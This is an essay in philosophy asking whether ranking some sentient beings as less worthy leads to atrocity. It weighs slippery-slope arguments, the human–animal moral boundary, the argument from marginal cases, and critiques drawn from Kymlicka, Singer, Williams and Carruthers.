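# Does treating some sentient beings as less worthy lead to atrocity? The slippery-slope argument and its limits

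## What the argument says and the ideas it uses

Writers on slavery, genocide, disability and the treatment of animals often suspect that a society moves toward atrocity once it treats some sentient beings as worth less than others because of where they come from or what they are for. They hold that the safe course is never to start ranking beings this way. In a famous 1949 warning, the psychiatrist Leo Alexander traced the Nazi medical killings to a small early shift in doctors' attitudes. Philosophers call this kind of reasoning a slippery-slope argument. It opposes a first step on the ground that the step will lead to a much worse outcome or commits those who take it to accepting one.

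Spelled out, the argument runs like this:

1. A society ranks some sentient beings below others.
2. Over time the grounds for ranking spread to cover more beings, or the protections that the lower class still enjoys grow weaker.
3. Beings who used to stand above the line, human beings among them, end up below it.
4. People with power then do to the lower class what they would never do to equals: they enslave, sterilize or kill its members on a large scale.
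5. So the society should refuse the first ranking.

The argument's objection comes from step 4, not step 1, so someone could accept the argument and still think it harmless to count a hen's interests for less than a person's. The argument depends most on step 2, which is also the vaguest of the five steps because it combines two mechanisms. In one, the lower class grows, as when a rule aimed at foreigners comes to cover citizens with foreign parents. In the other, the class stays the same size but the treatment of its members gets worse, so a society can reach atrocity without passing through step 3.

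### The basic terms

A *sentient being*, such as a dog, can have experiences that feel good or bad to it. An *interest*, in this literature, is anything that can make a being's life go better or worse, such as food, company or freedom from pain.

A being has *moral status* if its interests count for its own sake. A man who kicks his neighbor's bicycle wrongs the neighbor. If he kicks his neighbor's cat, most people would say that he also wrongs the cat, which means that the cat has moral status. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* distinguishes two views of the idea. For utilitarians, who judge acts by the total welfare they produce, a being has moral status when its welfare is included in the total. Other philosophers think that moral status gives a being protections that hold even when violating them would produce more total welfare. Some of them add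 that status comes in degrees. The highest degree, *full moral status*, includes a very strong presumption against killing the being or experimenting on it, even for the benefit of others.

*Ranking* means holding that an interest counts for less because of who has it. *Equal consideration* means giving similar interests the same weight, whoever has them. Suppose a banker and a prisoner arrive at a hospital with the same wrist fracture and the same amount of pain. A nurse who gives both the same painkiller at the same time considers them equally. If she makes the prisoner wait because she thinks his pain matters less than the banker's, she ranks them.

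Equal consideration does not require equal treatment. A fish can't vote, but this difference in treatment takes nothing from the fish, because it has no interest in elections. The philosopher Robert C. Jones makes the same point about pigs, whose lack of a vote does not show that their interests are of less moral concern. Young children can't vote either, and nobody infers that a child's toothache matters less than an adult's. But if a fish with a hook through its mouth and a person with a hook through the lip feel equally intense pain for the same time, someone who gives the fish's pain a tenth of the weight because it is only a fish is ranking the fish below the person.

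The pains in the example are equal by stipulation. A person who doubts that fish feel as much as people do is disputing a fact, perhaps wrongly, and is not yet ranking anyone. Someone who rescues a woman from a fire before a rabbit is not necessarily ranking the rabbit lower either. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, the woman may lose more by dying than the rabbit would, and that difference is compatible with equal status. A parent who has a stronger duty to her own child than to a stranger's does not rank the stranger's child lower. To find out whether a practice involves ranking, one has to hold the size of the interest and any special relationships fixed, and ask whether the interest's weight still depends on whose it is.

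People give several kinds of reasons for ranking some beings above others, and one is that their capacities differ. A *capacity* is something a being can actually do or undergo, such as feeling pain, planning or using language. A four-year-old can feel hurt by an insult but can't compare two mortgages. Most capacities come in degrees, so a theory that bases moral status on one of them has to specify how much of it is enough. *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* addresses this problem.

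*Origin* covers how a being came to exist and what it descends from: ancestry, caste, species, or, for artificial beings, manufacture. Hereditary titles are a mild and familiar example of ranking by origin. In the British peerage, an earl outranks a viscount, who outranks a baron, and a child can inherit a title without having done anything to earn it.

*Function* is the use or role that others assign to a being. Poultry farmers sort chickens into "layers" and "broilers", labels that mostly describe the farmers' plans for the birds. In *Rethinking Human Rights for a More-Than-Human World*, the political philosopher Will Kymlicka (2024) discusses a 2022 ruling in which Ecuador's Constitutional Court based a legal distinction on function. The case concerned Estrellita, a captive monkey. The court held that individual wild animals have rights, including a right to behave according to their instincts.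 It withheld those rights from domesticated animals, citing their use for food, transport, clothing, pest control and recreation. On that reasoning, a wild boar would have rights that a farm pig lacks, though the two have much the same capacities.

*Moral individualism* is the view that how others may treat a being depends on its own characteristics, not on its group. It conflicts with *speciesism*, which means giving a being's interests less weight because of its species. Some writers use "speciesism" only for cases they consider unjustified. That makes speciesism wrong by definition, so the neutral sense is more useful for asking whether giving less weight to some beings' interests because of their species is ever right.

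### Causal and logical slopes

An argument can get from step 1 to step 4 in two quite different ways. In a *causal* slope, the first step makes the last one more likely. People get used to the new arrangement, officials treat it as a precedent, or those who already wanted the final outcome gain influence. *Slippery Slope Arguments*, an overview in the journal Philosophy Compass, calls these arguments "empirical" and gives the stock example that if a country permits voluntary euthanasia, doctors will end up killing patients who never asked to die. This is a prediction, so its strength depends on the evidence that each step leads to the next.

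In a *logical* slope, the reason for the first step supports the last step equally well, so anyone who accepts that reason is committed to both. The argument doesn't predict that anyone will take the last step. The euthanasia debate also has a version of this argument, which *Slippery Slope Arguments* takes from John Keown's work. A doctor who agrees to end a patient's life at the patient's request has already judged that this patient would be better off dead. The same judgment could apply to a patient who is unable to ask, so the principle behind the first killing seems to support the second.

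Applied to ranking, the logical slope is roughly that if people may discount animals' interests because animals reason less well, the same reason supports discounting the interests of any human who reasons less well, or is believed to. Aristotle drew such a line among humans. *Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status* (2021) describes his theory that some people lacked the capacities for significant deliberation and foresight, and were therefore "natural slaves" who needed masters.

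A logical slope shows only that two cases must be judged alike, so people can argue from it in either direction. One listener may conclude that animals' lack of reason doesn't justify discounting their interests. Another, who is quite sure that discounting animals is fine, could use the same link to argue that discounting some humans is fine too. Most people who make the argument count on their audience to find the last step so repugnant that it will reject the first.

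Another version of the argument works by small steps. Between the most intelligent human and the least intelligent sentient being, there may be a long series in which no two neighbors differ enough to matter. Someone might infer from this that no difference along the whole series matters. Philosophers widely reject that inference. For example, some men are bald even though the border between bald and hairy is vague.

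The causal and logical slopes often appear together, but it is useful to distinguish them because either can hold without the other. A causal slope can depend on resemblances that people merely perceive. Someone might be confident that there is a sound moral difference between a pig and a person with a severe intellectual disability, and still fear that health ministry officials trying to cut costs will fail to see it. Conversely, many people justify eating pigs by the pigs' low intelligence and also care devotedly for a parent with advanced dementia. If their reasons are inconsistent, the inconsistency has not yet led them to treat the parent as less worthy.

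### Two rival versions

The numbered argument leaves open which ranking is the dangerous first one, and here people who fear the same ending give opposite advice.

In what can be called the ranking version of the argument, the path to atrocity starts when people place any sentient being below another, which in most tellings means placing animals below humans. *Animals, Slavery, And The Holocaust*, an essay in the journal Logos, argues that once humans had set up a great divide between themselves and animals, and could use and kill animals with impunity, they could treat captives, enemies and strangers as animals too. They called these people dogs, rats and vermin, which the essay says "sets them up for humiliation, exploitation, and murder."

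The blurring version of the argument holds that the divide between humans and animals protects people, and that weakening it leads to atrocity. Its defenders want a *species line*, a moral boundary that gives all human beings, and only them, the highest status. They worry about *dehumanization*, which means regarding or portraying people as lacking qualities thought to make someone fully human. Kymlicka points out that those who dehumanize others usually accept that their victims belong to the species *Homo sapiens*. They tend to grant them the fear and contentment that people also see in animals, but deny them guilt, curiosity or self-restraint. People who seem to lack self-restraint then seem governable only by force. He reports that the African American civil rights movement often insisted on a sharp human–animal boundary in its legal work for this reason. Defenders of the line fear that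 if it blurs, vulnerable groups will be the first whose humanity is questioned.

Both sides of the argument can cite the Nazi case. In *Understanding Nazi Animal Protection and the Holocaust*, Arluke and Sax note that a regime of extreme cruelty to people also passed extensive laws to protect animals. They conclude, in a passage reproduced in CounterPunch's *Feeling Their Pain* (2016), that Nazi German identity "relied on the blurring of boundaries between humans and animals". This seems to support keeping a firm line between humans and other species, but the same sentence also describes a new hierarchy of descent, with "Aryan" Germans as breeding stock and Jews among the "lower animals", so the Nazis were ranking as well as blurring. In a passage from his book on animals in the Third Reich, quoted by the advocacy group United Poultry Concerns, Sax writes that forcing naked victims to huddle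 together "made the killing of people seem like the slaughtering of animals." Presumably this made the killing easier only because the killers already thought little of slaughtering animals.

Defenders of the two versions agree on more than they tend to admit, because both think it is dangerous for a human being to fall into the class that animals occupy. Defenders of the ranking version would abolish the low class, while those of the blurring version would keep every human being out of it. Kymlicka treats the choice between these rival strategies as an empirical question, which seems right as far as the danger to humans goes. "Blurring" is ambiguous, since one can blur the line by raising animals or by lowering people, and it is far from obvious that the two carry the same risk.

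### The historical question and the moral one

Historians and psychologists can gather evidence on whether ranking sentient beings has led to atrocity, but evidence about consequences doesn't by itself settle when a distinction between beings is justified and when it is prejudice.

Kymlicka distinguishes two motives for ranking humans above animals, which correspond to this difference. The Catholic philosopher Jacques Maritain, one of the theorists behind the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, believed that only humans bear God's image and have immortal souls. His commitment to the hierarchy was intrinsic, because he thought it was true. Other advocates of human rights don't believe this but keep the hierarchy for strategic reasons, because they think it protects vulnerable people. Evidence that it fails to protect them would defeat the strategic case for the hierarchy but not Maritain's.

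The argument has a similar gap when it is applied to animals. Kant argued that people should avoid cruelty to animals because it might breed habits that lead them to mistreat humans. If he was right, people have a good reason to be kind to a dog, but, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes of arguments like this one, the reason is not for the dog's sake. The same is true for someone who thinks that some humans lack full moral status but wants everyone to treat them as if they had it, for fear that officials would otherwise set the threshold wherever it suited them. So even a completely successful slippery-slope argument would show only that ranking beings is too dangerous to try, not that they are equals.

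Ranking some beings as less worthy can be wrong even if it never leads to worse treatment of others. A society could discount the suffering of hens for a thousand years without extending that attitude to anyone else, and the hens would be no better off for it. Those who think a hen's pain counts as much as similar human pain would locate the atrocity at step 1 and would not need the rest of the argument to condemn it.

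The dispute involves three positions on the moral question. The no-ranking view, which Peter Singer has done most to popularize, holds that similar interests deserve equal weight whichever sentient being has them. The species-line view gives the highest status to all humans and only humans, regardless of any being's abilities. The capacities view bases each being's status on its own abilities. *Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status* reports that this view led Jeff McMahan to suggest an intermediate status for both human infants and "higher primates." Defenders of either of the first two views can cite a slippery slope in its favor. Defenders of the capacities view have to answer both warnings, because it permits ranking and also allows some humans to rank below others.

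## The case against ranking sentient beings at all

Kymlicka (2017), a defender of human rights, makes the fullest argument that people would be safer without a hierarchy of species. In *Human rights without human supremacism*, he argues that defending these rights "on the backs of animals" is "philosophically suspect and politically self-defeating." He means that the reasons for placing all humans above all animals are poor, and that the hierarchy hurts the people its defenders hope to protect. A critic of ranking could rely on the philosophical charge alone, but the political one would remove a painful choice between protecting despised groups and protecting animals. If a steep hierarchy did protect those groups, nobody could "curb racism without throwing the animal under the bus," in a phrase of Alison Suen's that Kymlicka quotes.

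### Human rights without human superiority

In the 1940s Maritain assumed that people have rights because they stand above animals. According to Kymlicka, many theorists from the 1980s to the early 2000s dropped this premise. Henry Shue (1980) and James Nickel (1987) started from basic interests such as security, subsistence and liberty, identified the standard threats to them, and asked what institutions must do about those threats. On this account a prisoner has a right not to be beaten because he has an interest in bodily security, violent guards are a standard threat to it, and the state can restrain them. The argument doesn't depend on whether he is superior to a horse. Later theorists who started from vulnerability, care, or people's capabilities didn't need the comparison either.

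The same reasoning might imply that the horse has a right not to be beaten. Shue and Nickel drew on Joel Feinberg's analysis of rights, and Feinberg defended the possibility of animal rights in a 1974 article, which Nickel acknowledged in a footnote. Neither Shue nor Nickel endorsed animal rights, but neither thought it a flaw in his theory that it might lead to them. Kymlicka relies heavily on this. He is right that human rights theory doesn't need to assume that humans are superior, but that doesn't show the assumption is false. He also suspects that many of these theorists were unsure what to think about animals.

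Since about 2010 some writers, including George Kateb and Jeremy Waldron, have revived the hierarchy by basing human rights on a dignity that raises people above animals. Kymlicka points out that someone who terrorizes a cow with a cattle prod harms her well-being and exploits her vulnerability, so a theory that bases rights on either of these will tend to cover cows. It is much less obvious that he violates her dignity. Kymlicka infers that dignity attracts some theorists because it excludes animals, though he grants that many people who use the word have no such aim. This inference is a weak argument against the dignity theories, since people can hold a true view for a self-serving reason.

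His better argument is that any capacity used to rank humans above animals will exclude some humans. If the capacity is language, a newborn lacks it, and a stroke can destroy an old man's speech and comprehension. If it is the ability to choose moral principles and live by them, a woman with a profound intellectual disability may never have it. A theorist can lower the standard until all these people meet it, but many dogs and pigs will then meet it too. Excluding some humans is especially awkward for a theory of human rights, because infants and severely disabled people can do so little to defend themselves. The theorist may answer that dignity belongs to humans as a kind, whatever each of them can do. But then the capacity no longer explains why a particular infant has dignity, and the theorist must give another reason why belonging to the kind matters.

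The no-ranking view also has a threshold, because it protects only sentient beings. A patient in an irreversible coma has no experiences, so it doesn't protect that patient. Defenders can reply that such a patient can't suffer from neglect, whereas a newborn can. That is an advantage of drawing the line at sentience, but it depends on doctors recognizing sentience correctly, and they sometimes mistake a conscious patient for an unconscious one.

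### A class that people can fall into

The political charge relies on the ranking version of the slippery slope, in which human victims can be put in the low class kept for animals. In *Racism, Speciesism, and the Argument from Analogy*, the philosopher Kristian Cantens (2024) writes that as long as people routinely maim and kill animals without remorse, likening humans to animals will be an effective way to dehumanize them.

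Cantens draws on Karl Jacoby, who thinks it is no coincidence that the earliest evidence of both agriculture and slavery comes from the Middle East. Farming took more labor than hunting and gathering, and slaveholders could control people with the whips, chains, brands and castration that farmers already used on livestock. The Sumerians used the same term, *amar-kud*, for castrated slave boys and for castrated young donkeys, horses and oxen.

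In the United States, animal comparisons often served the interests of the people making them. *A Closer Look at Dangerous Crossings* (Struthers Montford, 2017) summarizes research by the political scientist Claire Jean Kim on how white Americans placed other groups in the "borderlands" between human and animal. Colonists likened Native Americans to wolves, partly because Native Americans neither farmed animals nor held land as private property, and the comparison helped the colonists take the land. In San Francisco, where white workingmen were competing with Chinese immigrants for jobs, an 1885 municipal report described life in Chinatown as not much above that of "the rats on the waterfront."

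The low standing of animals was clearly useful to people who wanted land or jobs, but it is hard to tell how much of the harm it caused. The white workers had a motive to drive out the Chinese with or without the rat imagery, and persecutors can use other labels, such as traitor, heretic or witch, that don't depend on the status of any animal.

Kymlicka expects that raising the status of real animals would greatly weaken dehumanizing comparisons to them. But on Cantens's account, colonial racism defined "the Animal" as whatever lacked the traits of an idealized European man, and that stereotype might survive better treatment of real animals. Kymlicka does cite experiments in which reading that animals resemble humans reduced prejudice against human outgroups. Even so, he has softened his wording slightly. He had earlier called the strategy self-defeating, but in the 2024 restatement he writes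 that the strategic argument for hierarchy "may indeed be counterproductive".

### Two arguments against solitary confinement

Kymlicka illustrates the choice with solitary confinement, which campaigners can oppose in two ways. They can argue that people, like other social animals, need company, and that years alone in a cell damage a prisoner much as isolation damages a captive elephant or parrot. Or they can argue from human superiority and object that the prison is treating a person like an animal.

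The familiar argument from superiority persuades only people who already see the prisoner as fully human. A warden who thinks the prisoner has behaved like an animal may agree that cages are for animals and conclude that he belongs in one. The warden can't dismiss the argument from needs in the same way, because a violent man still needs company.

Guenther (2012), in *Beyond Dehumanization*, finds this problem in *Madrid v. Gomez*, a 1995 case about whether the treatment of prisoners at California's Pelican Bay prison was unconstitutionally cruel and unusual. She argues that the language of dehumanization in the case fails to describe the harm of isolation and leaves the hierarchy of human over animal in place. That hierarchy, she writes, "rebounds against prisoners", above all those whom others already see as less than human because of their race or sexuality.

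Kymlicka admits that nobody had directly tested whether the argument from needs would persuade more judges or voters than the other argument. A researcher could present each argument to a similar group of voters and compare their support for ending the practice. The results might well be mixed. Many people know that isolation distresses zoo animals and accept it anyway, so comparing a prisoner to a parrot could make the prisoner's distress seem more tolerable to them.

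The argument from needs may also leave out part of the wrong. A prisoner, unlike a parrot, can suffer from knowing that his guards think him less than a man. But someone who rejects ranking can count avoiding this humiliation as another of the man's interests, without placing him above the parrot.

### The lesson of past exclusions

Another argument for the no-ranking view is historical. Slaveholders and colonizers mostly believed they had good reasons for giving other people's interests little weight, and later generations found those reasons worthless. People who discount animals' interests today also believe they have good reasons, so they should suspect that they are making the same kind of mistake.

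Some past exclusions were made with alarming confidence. The Prindle Institute notes that white scientists in the nineteenth century widely agreed that African Americans were impervious to pain. But the argument from past mistakes generalizes from a biased sample, because it counts the exclusions that people came to regret and omits the ones they still accept. Almost everyone denies moral status to wheat, bacteria and bicycles, and later generations have not come to regret it. If the sample included every exclusion that seemed justified at the time, the share of mistakes would look much smaller. It also isn't clear how to count the cases, since the exclusion of plants could be one case or several hundred thousand.

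A defender of the argument could rule out wheat and bicycles by restricting the sample to sentient beings. But then nearly all the settled cases involve humans, and the main exclusion people still accept, that of animals, is the one in dispute. So the induction will persuade only someone who already thinks excluding a pig is more like excluding a slave than like excluding wheat. The pig's sentience is a good reason to think so, but given that reason, the history adds little.

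A more modest version of the argument survives. The people who excluded others in ways now regretted usually benefited from doing so, and they often relied on convenient factual claims they made little effort to check. People who eat or sell animals also benefit from a low estimate of what animals feel. That is a good reason to examine their justifications more closely than usual, though some might still be sound.

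The nineteenth-century belief that Black people felt less pain than white people is also a problem for the no-ranking view, because a rule against ranking doesn't stop people from getting the facts wrong in their own favor. The scientists who claimed this didn't need to argue that equal pain mattered less in a Black person. A slaveholder who believed them could have professed equal consideration and continued to whip the people he enslaved.

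### The comparisons with slavery and the Holocaust

Some critics of ranking compare the treatment of animals with atrocities against people. Marjorie Spiegel's *The Dreaded Comparison* compares it with the enslavement of Black people, and Charles Patterson's *Eternal Treblinka* (2002) with the Nazi camps. Such a comparison can mean that the wrongs are similar in kind, that they are equally bad, or that one helped to cause the other. *Can the Treatment of Animals Be Compared to the Holocaust?* defends the comparison only "in certain relevant respects" and grants that no two cases of oppression are quite the same.

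In 2003 the campaigning group PETA began touring "The Holocaust on Your Plate", an exhibit of panels six feet high and ten feet wide, which Cantens describes in detail. One panel paired an emaciated Jewish prisoner with a cow whose ribs stuck out. Matt Prescott, who devised the exhibit and had lost relatives in the Holocaust, said that the same mindset lay behind the treatment of both: people think they may do anything to those they judge different or inferior. PETA withdrew the exhibit in 2005 after widespread condemnation, and that year launched another, "Are Animals the New Slaves?" Scot X. Esdaile, a former president of the NAACP's New Haven chapter, responded, "You have used us enough." Versions of the second exhibit appeared until 2011.

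PETA was not alone in this. Wrenn's *Appropriating Anti-Slavery Abolitionism in Anti-Speciesism Claimsmaking* examined four decades of animal advocacy and found many kinds of campaigners borrowing the antislavery movement's language and symbols, not always accurately.

Spiegel replies to those who take offense that the comparison is "offensive only to the speciesist", since likening someone to an animal is no insult if animals aren't inferior. But while PETA wanted to raise the cow to the level of the prisoner, a viewer can also see the prisoner lowered to the level of the cow, as the Nazis intended. Cantens takes this point from Samantha Pergadia and adds that people can object to the comparison without believing in human superiority. He thinks being cast as an animal is a distinctive injury that only humans can suffer, and that those who class it as "arbitrary discrimination", along with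 the mistreatment of hens, miss what is wrong with it. Another objection concerns who may use a people's history. *The ‘Other’ in the Context of Human Slavery and Genocide* cites Kalechofsky's warning that Jews have reason to be wary when others transfer Jewish history into new contexts, since it often ends up being used as a weapon against them.

Kim criticizes the purpose of the comparisons. In a passage that Cantens quotes, she writes that someone whose real concern is one cause "seizes upon" another that already has public sympathy and declares the two equal. The suffering of enslaved people then becomes a means of winning an argument about chickens. Kim thinks this leads to "mutual disavowal", in which each group elevates its own claims and dismisses the other's. Struthers Montford recounts one of her examples, a dispute over the sale of live animals in San Francisco's Chinatown. Animal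 advocates made charges of cruelty as if racism no longer existed. Some Chinese residents called the charges a racist attack and left the animals' suffering out of the discussion.

Kim holds in *Animals, Feminism, and Antiblackness* that the human–animal hierarchy is "mapped onto, and secured by, an antiblack racial order." She wants advocates to take both kinds of injustice seriously together, and she thinks they can do so and still criticize a particular tradition. She objects to a way of campaigning, so someone who agrees with her can still reject every ranking of sentient beings. But her objection is a reason to doubt that attacking the hierarchy will automatically help the people at the bottom of it. Many of the people whose history PETA used for images felt ranked by its exhibits, even though PETA designed them to end ranking.

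### Unequal treatment without ranking

The no-ranking view still permits unequal treatment where interests differ. A fish, for example, has no use for a vote. Even Donaldson and Kymlicka's *Zoopolis* (2011), which proposes citizenship for domesticated animals, doesn't offer it to wild ones. Grandjean (2014) objects in *Political Animals?* that animals lack the responsibility and accountability that citizenship involves. If he is right, citizenship is the wrong status for a dog, but the dog's pain could still count as much as anyone's.

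Refusing to rank sentient beings does not by itself forbid harming one to benefit others. Kymlicka wants basic rights that would forbid this, but a government that scrupulously practiced Singer's equal consideration might still kill a few people to benefit many. Someone who fears atrocity therefore has a reason to want rights as well as equality.

The hardest cases concern what people think they owe other humans because they are human. Cantens, following the philosopher Cora Diamond, observes that it wrongs a newborn to give it a number instead of a name, and wrongs the dead to deny them a funeral, in ways that suffering can't fully explain. He holds that a morally important difference between humans and animals need not amount to a hierarchy. People can name newborns and hold funerals while still giving equal weight to equal pain. But suppose a hiker with one dose of painkiller comes across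 an injured stranger and an injured dog, both in the same pain. If the human bond means the stranger must always get the dose, the dog's pain counts for less because of its species, and that is ranking. A defender of the no-ranking view has to either condemn favoring the stranger as prejudice or treat humanity as something like a very large family, whose members may favor one another as parents favor their own children.

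## The case for one firm line around all human beings

Defenders of the species line want people to value every human being roughly as a mother loves her child, without requiring them to pass a test, and they have a practical reason. People can fail a test of intelligence, self-control or usefulness, and officials who want to exclude more people can make the test harder. A government that wants to be rid of an unpopular group can't do this if equal worth depends only on being human, because every member of the group qualifies.

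A line that protects everyone inside it can still be unfair to those outside, so its defenders also have to explain why being human should matter. Their explanations differ a good deal.

### A high rank for everyone

Several of the best-known explanations use the word "dignity". Pablo Gilabert, a philosopher who wants to keep the word without the hierarchy, discusses three of them in *Inclusive Dignity*. Maritain, writing in the 1940s, thought that human rights uphold "the radical distinction between persons and all other beings" and free people from "animality". He presumably meant people's own appetites as well as other animals, since he wrote of an animality that "enslaves" man.

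George Kateb (2011) makes the case without appealing to God. He writes that "on earth, humanity is the greatest type of being", and that every member deserves treatment in keeping with the species' high worth. On this view, a night porter who has never painted a picture or proved a theorem shares the standing of a species that includes painters and mathematicians. The idea is generous, but it isn't obvious why some people's achievements should raise the standing of others. Mediocre violinists don't gain standing from great ones, and humanity has produced torturers as well as mathematicians.

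Jeremy Waldron starts from an older use of "dignity" to mean social rank, in which a duke had a dignity that a peasant lacked. One way to make them equals is to give everybody the duke's rank. Some people fear that a society without ranks would treat everyone like an animal, and Waldron (2012) answers that human dignity offers an alternative. He later called himself "a strong believer" in the idea that humans are equals on a basis that sets them apart from animals, though he grants that human equality doesn't logically require such a distinction.

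Gilabert sees why it is tempting to add animals to this picture as a lower rank. High rank is comparative, so if everyone is a duke, dukes outrank nobody unless some other class of beings ranks below them.

### The argument from marginal cases

Nobody can show that an infant has an immortal soul or that a pig lacks one, so Maritain's theory is hard to test. Theories that rely on an observable capacity face the difficulty Kymlicka raises, that some humans lack it. The Greek philosopher Porphyry used this point against meat-eating in the third century. Jan Narveson, who opposed the argument, named it the *argument from marginal cases* in 1977. "Marginal" is a poor word for babies and disabled people, and some writers prefer "species overlap".

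Singer gave the argument its best-known modern form. In a passage that Francis and Norman, in *Some Animals Are More Equal than Others*, quote, he says that a trait common to all humans must be a "lowest common denominator", and the catch is that some animals will have it too. In steps:

1. Suppose that a certain capacity gives humans the highest moral status, and that any being without it lacks that status.
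2. If all animals lack the capacity, some humans lack it as well, and so they lack the highest status.
3. If all humans have the capacity, some animals have it as well, and so they have the highest status.
4. So no capacity gives the highest status to all humans and only to them.

The conclusion doesn't settle whether to raise the status of animals or lower that of some humans. Tom Regan, a philosopher of animal rights, therefore distinguished two versions of the argument. The weaker version holds that *if* humans without reason or language have certain rights, animals with similar capacities have them too. This protects nobody by itself. The stronger version adds that these humans do have the rights. Defenders of the species line fear that people will apply the comparison consistently by lowering the status of some humans. R. G. Frey, who accepted the comparison, concluded that experiments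 on some severely impaired humans could be permissible, although widespread public opposition might count against them.

Some defenders of the line reply that a baby will one day reason, but that doesn't cover a woman whose disability means she never will. Others appeal to what is normal for a species. Tibor Machan compares humans who lack moral agency to broken chairs, which are no good to sit on but are still chairs. James Rachels answered by imagining a chimpanzee who learns to read and write. If treatment should follow what is normal for the species, a university would have to turn him away because chimpanzees don't normally read. Machan's comparison is also weak because people make chairs for sitting, whereas a woman with a profound disability wasn't made for a purpose that she fails to serve.

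The argument does leave one position untouched. Someone can say that being human matters in itself, with no help from any capacity.

### Loyalty to one's own species

Bernard Williams took this position in a late lecture, *The Human Prejudice*. On Grau's reading in *A Sensible Speciesism?* (2016), Williams begins by denying that the universe has a scale of importance on which humans could rank high or low. People who put humans first need only mean that "human beings matter more to us".

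A critic will object that a white supremacist could say the same of white people. Williams answers that the two attitudes have worked differently in practice. Racists who have to defend themselves usually make claims about intelligence or character, which turn out to be rationalizations. But a firefighter who enters a burning house because there is a human being inside doesn't seem to need a further reason. Julian Savulescu objects that this difference is an accident, since a racist could also decline to give reasons. Grau replies that Williams was describing how these attitudes have worked in practice, and that Williams admitted the difference doesn't prove that favoring humans is free of prejudice. This is a fair defense of Williams, but it concedes most of the critic's point, because a racist who said only "he's one of us" would be no better than one who cited bad science.

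Williams is more persuasive when he asks his critics to justify their own view. Philosophers who reject the species line usually favor some other property, such as sentience or rationality. If they favor it because people value it, the same reason supports being human. If they think it is simply better, they seem to be relying on the cosmic scale again. This reply works well against appeals to rationality but less well against appeals to suffering, because a fox in a trap minds the pain whether or not anyone else values foxes. A set of teaching notes, *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)*, points out that one can treat the badness of suffering as a starting point in ethics without claiming any cosmic viewpoint.

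Williams also doubts that impartial concern for all suffering is a sane ideal. An observer who took on all the suffering in the world would face "an unendurable nightmare" and want to destroy the planet. He thinks sympathy has to start from within a human life and can then extend to animals.

Williams imagines aliens who are wiser and better than humans and who conclude that the universe would improve if humans were gone. He suspects that people who reject the human prejudice would have to collaborate with them. Those who resist could appeal to loyalty to their species, much as a people might defend its culture against a conqueror. But they have a simpler reason to resist, because they don't want to die, and that is a reason under any theory that gives weight to their interests. Loyalty also gives the aliens a reason to favor each other, so appealing to it can't show them what is wrong with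 killing humans.

The comparison with ethnic loyalty is awkward for anyone who wants the species line to prevent atrocity, because lies and violence often accompany such loyalties, as Williams acknowledges. Grau defends something weaker than the species line. He holds that being human can matter morally, but he leaves open how much and allows that an animal could sometimes have equal or higher status.

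### Carruthers's slippery slope

Peter Carruthers defends the line without appealing to loyalty. In *Contractualism and Animals*, a chapter of his book *The Animals Issue* (1992), he assumes contractualism, the theory that moral rules are those that rational agents would agree on for living together. In John Rawls's version, the agents choose without knowing what position they will hold in society. They choose rules to protect themselves, and Carruthers assumes for the sake of argument that no animal is a rational agent, so animals have no rights. By the same reasoning, babies and people with advanced dementia would have none either.

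Carruthers makes the problem vivid with Astrid, an astronaut who has left Earth forever. If she has the *Mona Lisa* with her and throws darts at it out of boredom, he thinks she does nothing wrong. If she throws them at her senile grandfather, she plainly does, though nobody on Earth will ever know. (He agrees that it also seems wrong to throw them at her cat, and puts that problem off to a later chapter.)

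A contractualist could try to protect the grandfather by supposing that people would want the same rights if they became senile. But some people say they hope someone will kill them quickly if they reach that state, and Carruthers doubts that the senile person would still be the same person. He therefore turns to a slippery-slope argument. No sharp boundary separates babies from adults, or a forgetful old man from a very senile one. A theory that gave people rights in proportion to their rationality would be coherent, he grants, but unscrupulous people would abuse it. In principle, a well-informed public could resist by pointing out that rights increase as reason develops, so a baby's lack of rights implies nothing about an adult's. In practice, Carruthers writes, "most people are not very deeply theoretical." Once they were used to denying rights to some humans, they would draw further distinctions,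 for instance against sexual minorities or people of low intelligence. Rational agents who foresaw this would give every human being the same basic rights.

Carruthers sees no similar danger in excluding animals, because the boundary between humans and animals is sharp. He thinks hardly anyone would take seriously the argument that animals have no rights, so babies have none, so exterminating Jews is acceptable. He is probably right about that argument, but propagandists who called people rats didn't offer a chain of inferences, and, as Kymlicka notes, they usually knew that their victims were human.

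Carruthers also argues from social stability. Suppose the law protected children only out of respect for their parents' feelings, as it might protect a cherished Mercedes. If the Mercedes blocked the entrance to a mine and trapped a man inside for five days, he would be allowed to wreck it to get out. No parent could accept a child being killed for the same reason, so a society with such a law would be unstable.

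The obvious counterexample is infanticide. Many societies practiced it and still loved the children they kept and respected the lives of adults. Carruthers answers that custom and religion made these practices stable, whereas modern moral rules have to survive open argument. He also notes that most of these societies were close to starvation, and compares their situation to that of two divers trapped with too little oxygen for both, where one may kill the other to survive. With these replies, the argument still holds, but only as a claim that drawing lines among humans is dangerous for modern societies.

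Even modern societies may be able to draw some lines safely, as Carruthers accepts in the case of abortion. No clear line separates a fetus from a baby, but he thinks a rule withholding rights from fetuses could resist abuse, because people don't naturally respond to an early fetus as they do to a suffering infant. If he is right, a boundary within the human species can hold when people's feelings support it, even if it is blurred. The species boundary is also sharp partly by luck, because the populations that once linked humans to other apes have died out.

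### Protected for whose sake?

Tanner (2009) argues in *The Argument from Marginal Cases and the Slippery Slope Objection* that this kind of reasoning can't give infants and severely disabled people the *direct* moral status its defenders want for them. Direct moral status doesn't depend on effects on others. On Carruthers's account, the grandfather should be spared ultimately because rational people would be in danger if rules left humans like him unprotected. Most people would say the reason Astrid shouldn't throw the darts is that they hurt him.

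Carruthers has a partial answer. Regan had proposed treating babies *as if* they had rights, to encourage respect for rights generally. Carruthers claims to do better, because in contractualism a being has a right when rational agents would choose a rule that gives it one. On this view, the grandfather's right is real whatever the agents' motive for choosing the rule. Similarly, a defendant has a real right to a jury even if legislators created it mainly to keep judges honest.

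Scott Wilson's *Carruthers and the Argument from Marginal Cases* (2001) develops the point into a theory with two levels. At the practical level, people follow simple rules, and being human is reason enough not to be harmed. At the reflective level, where philosophers justify those rules, only rational agency counts. But Wilson argues that the same reasoning can give animals direct status at the practical level. If cruelty to dogs tends to make people cruel to each other, rational agents have a reason to adopt a simple rule against hurting dogs. In his essay *The Animals Issue* (not the book of the same name), Carruthers insists that infants and senile people make direct moral claims and animals make none. To defend this contrast, he needs evidence that indifference to disabled people spreads in a way that indifference to animals doesn't.

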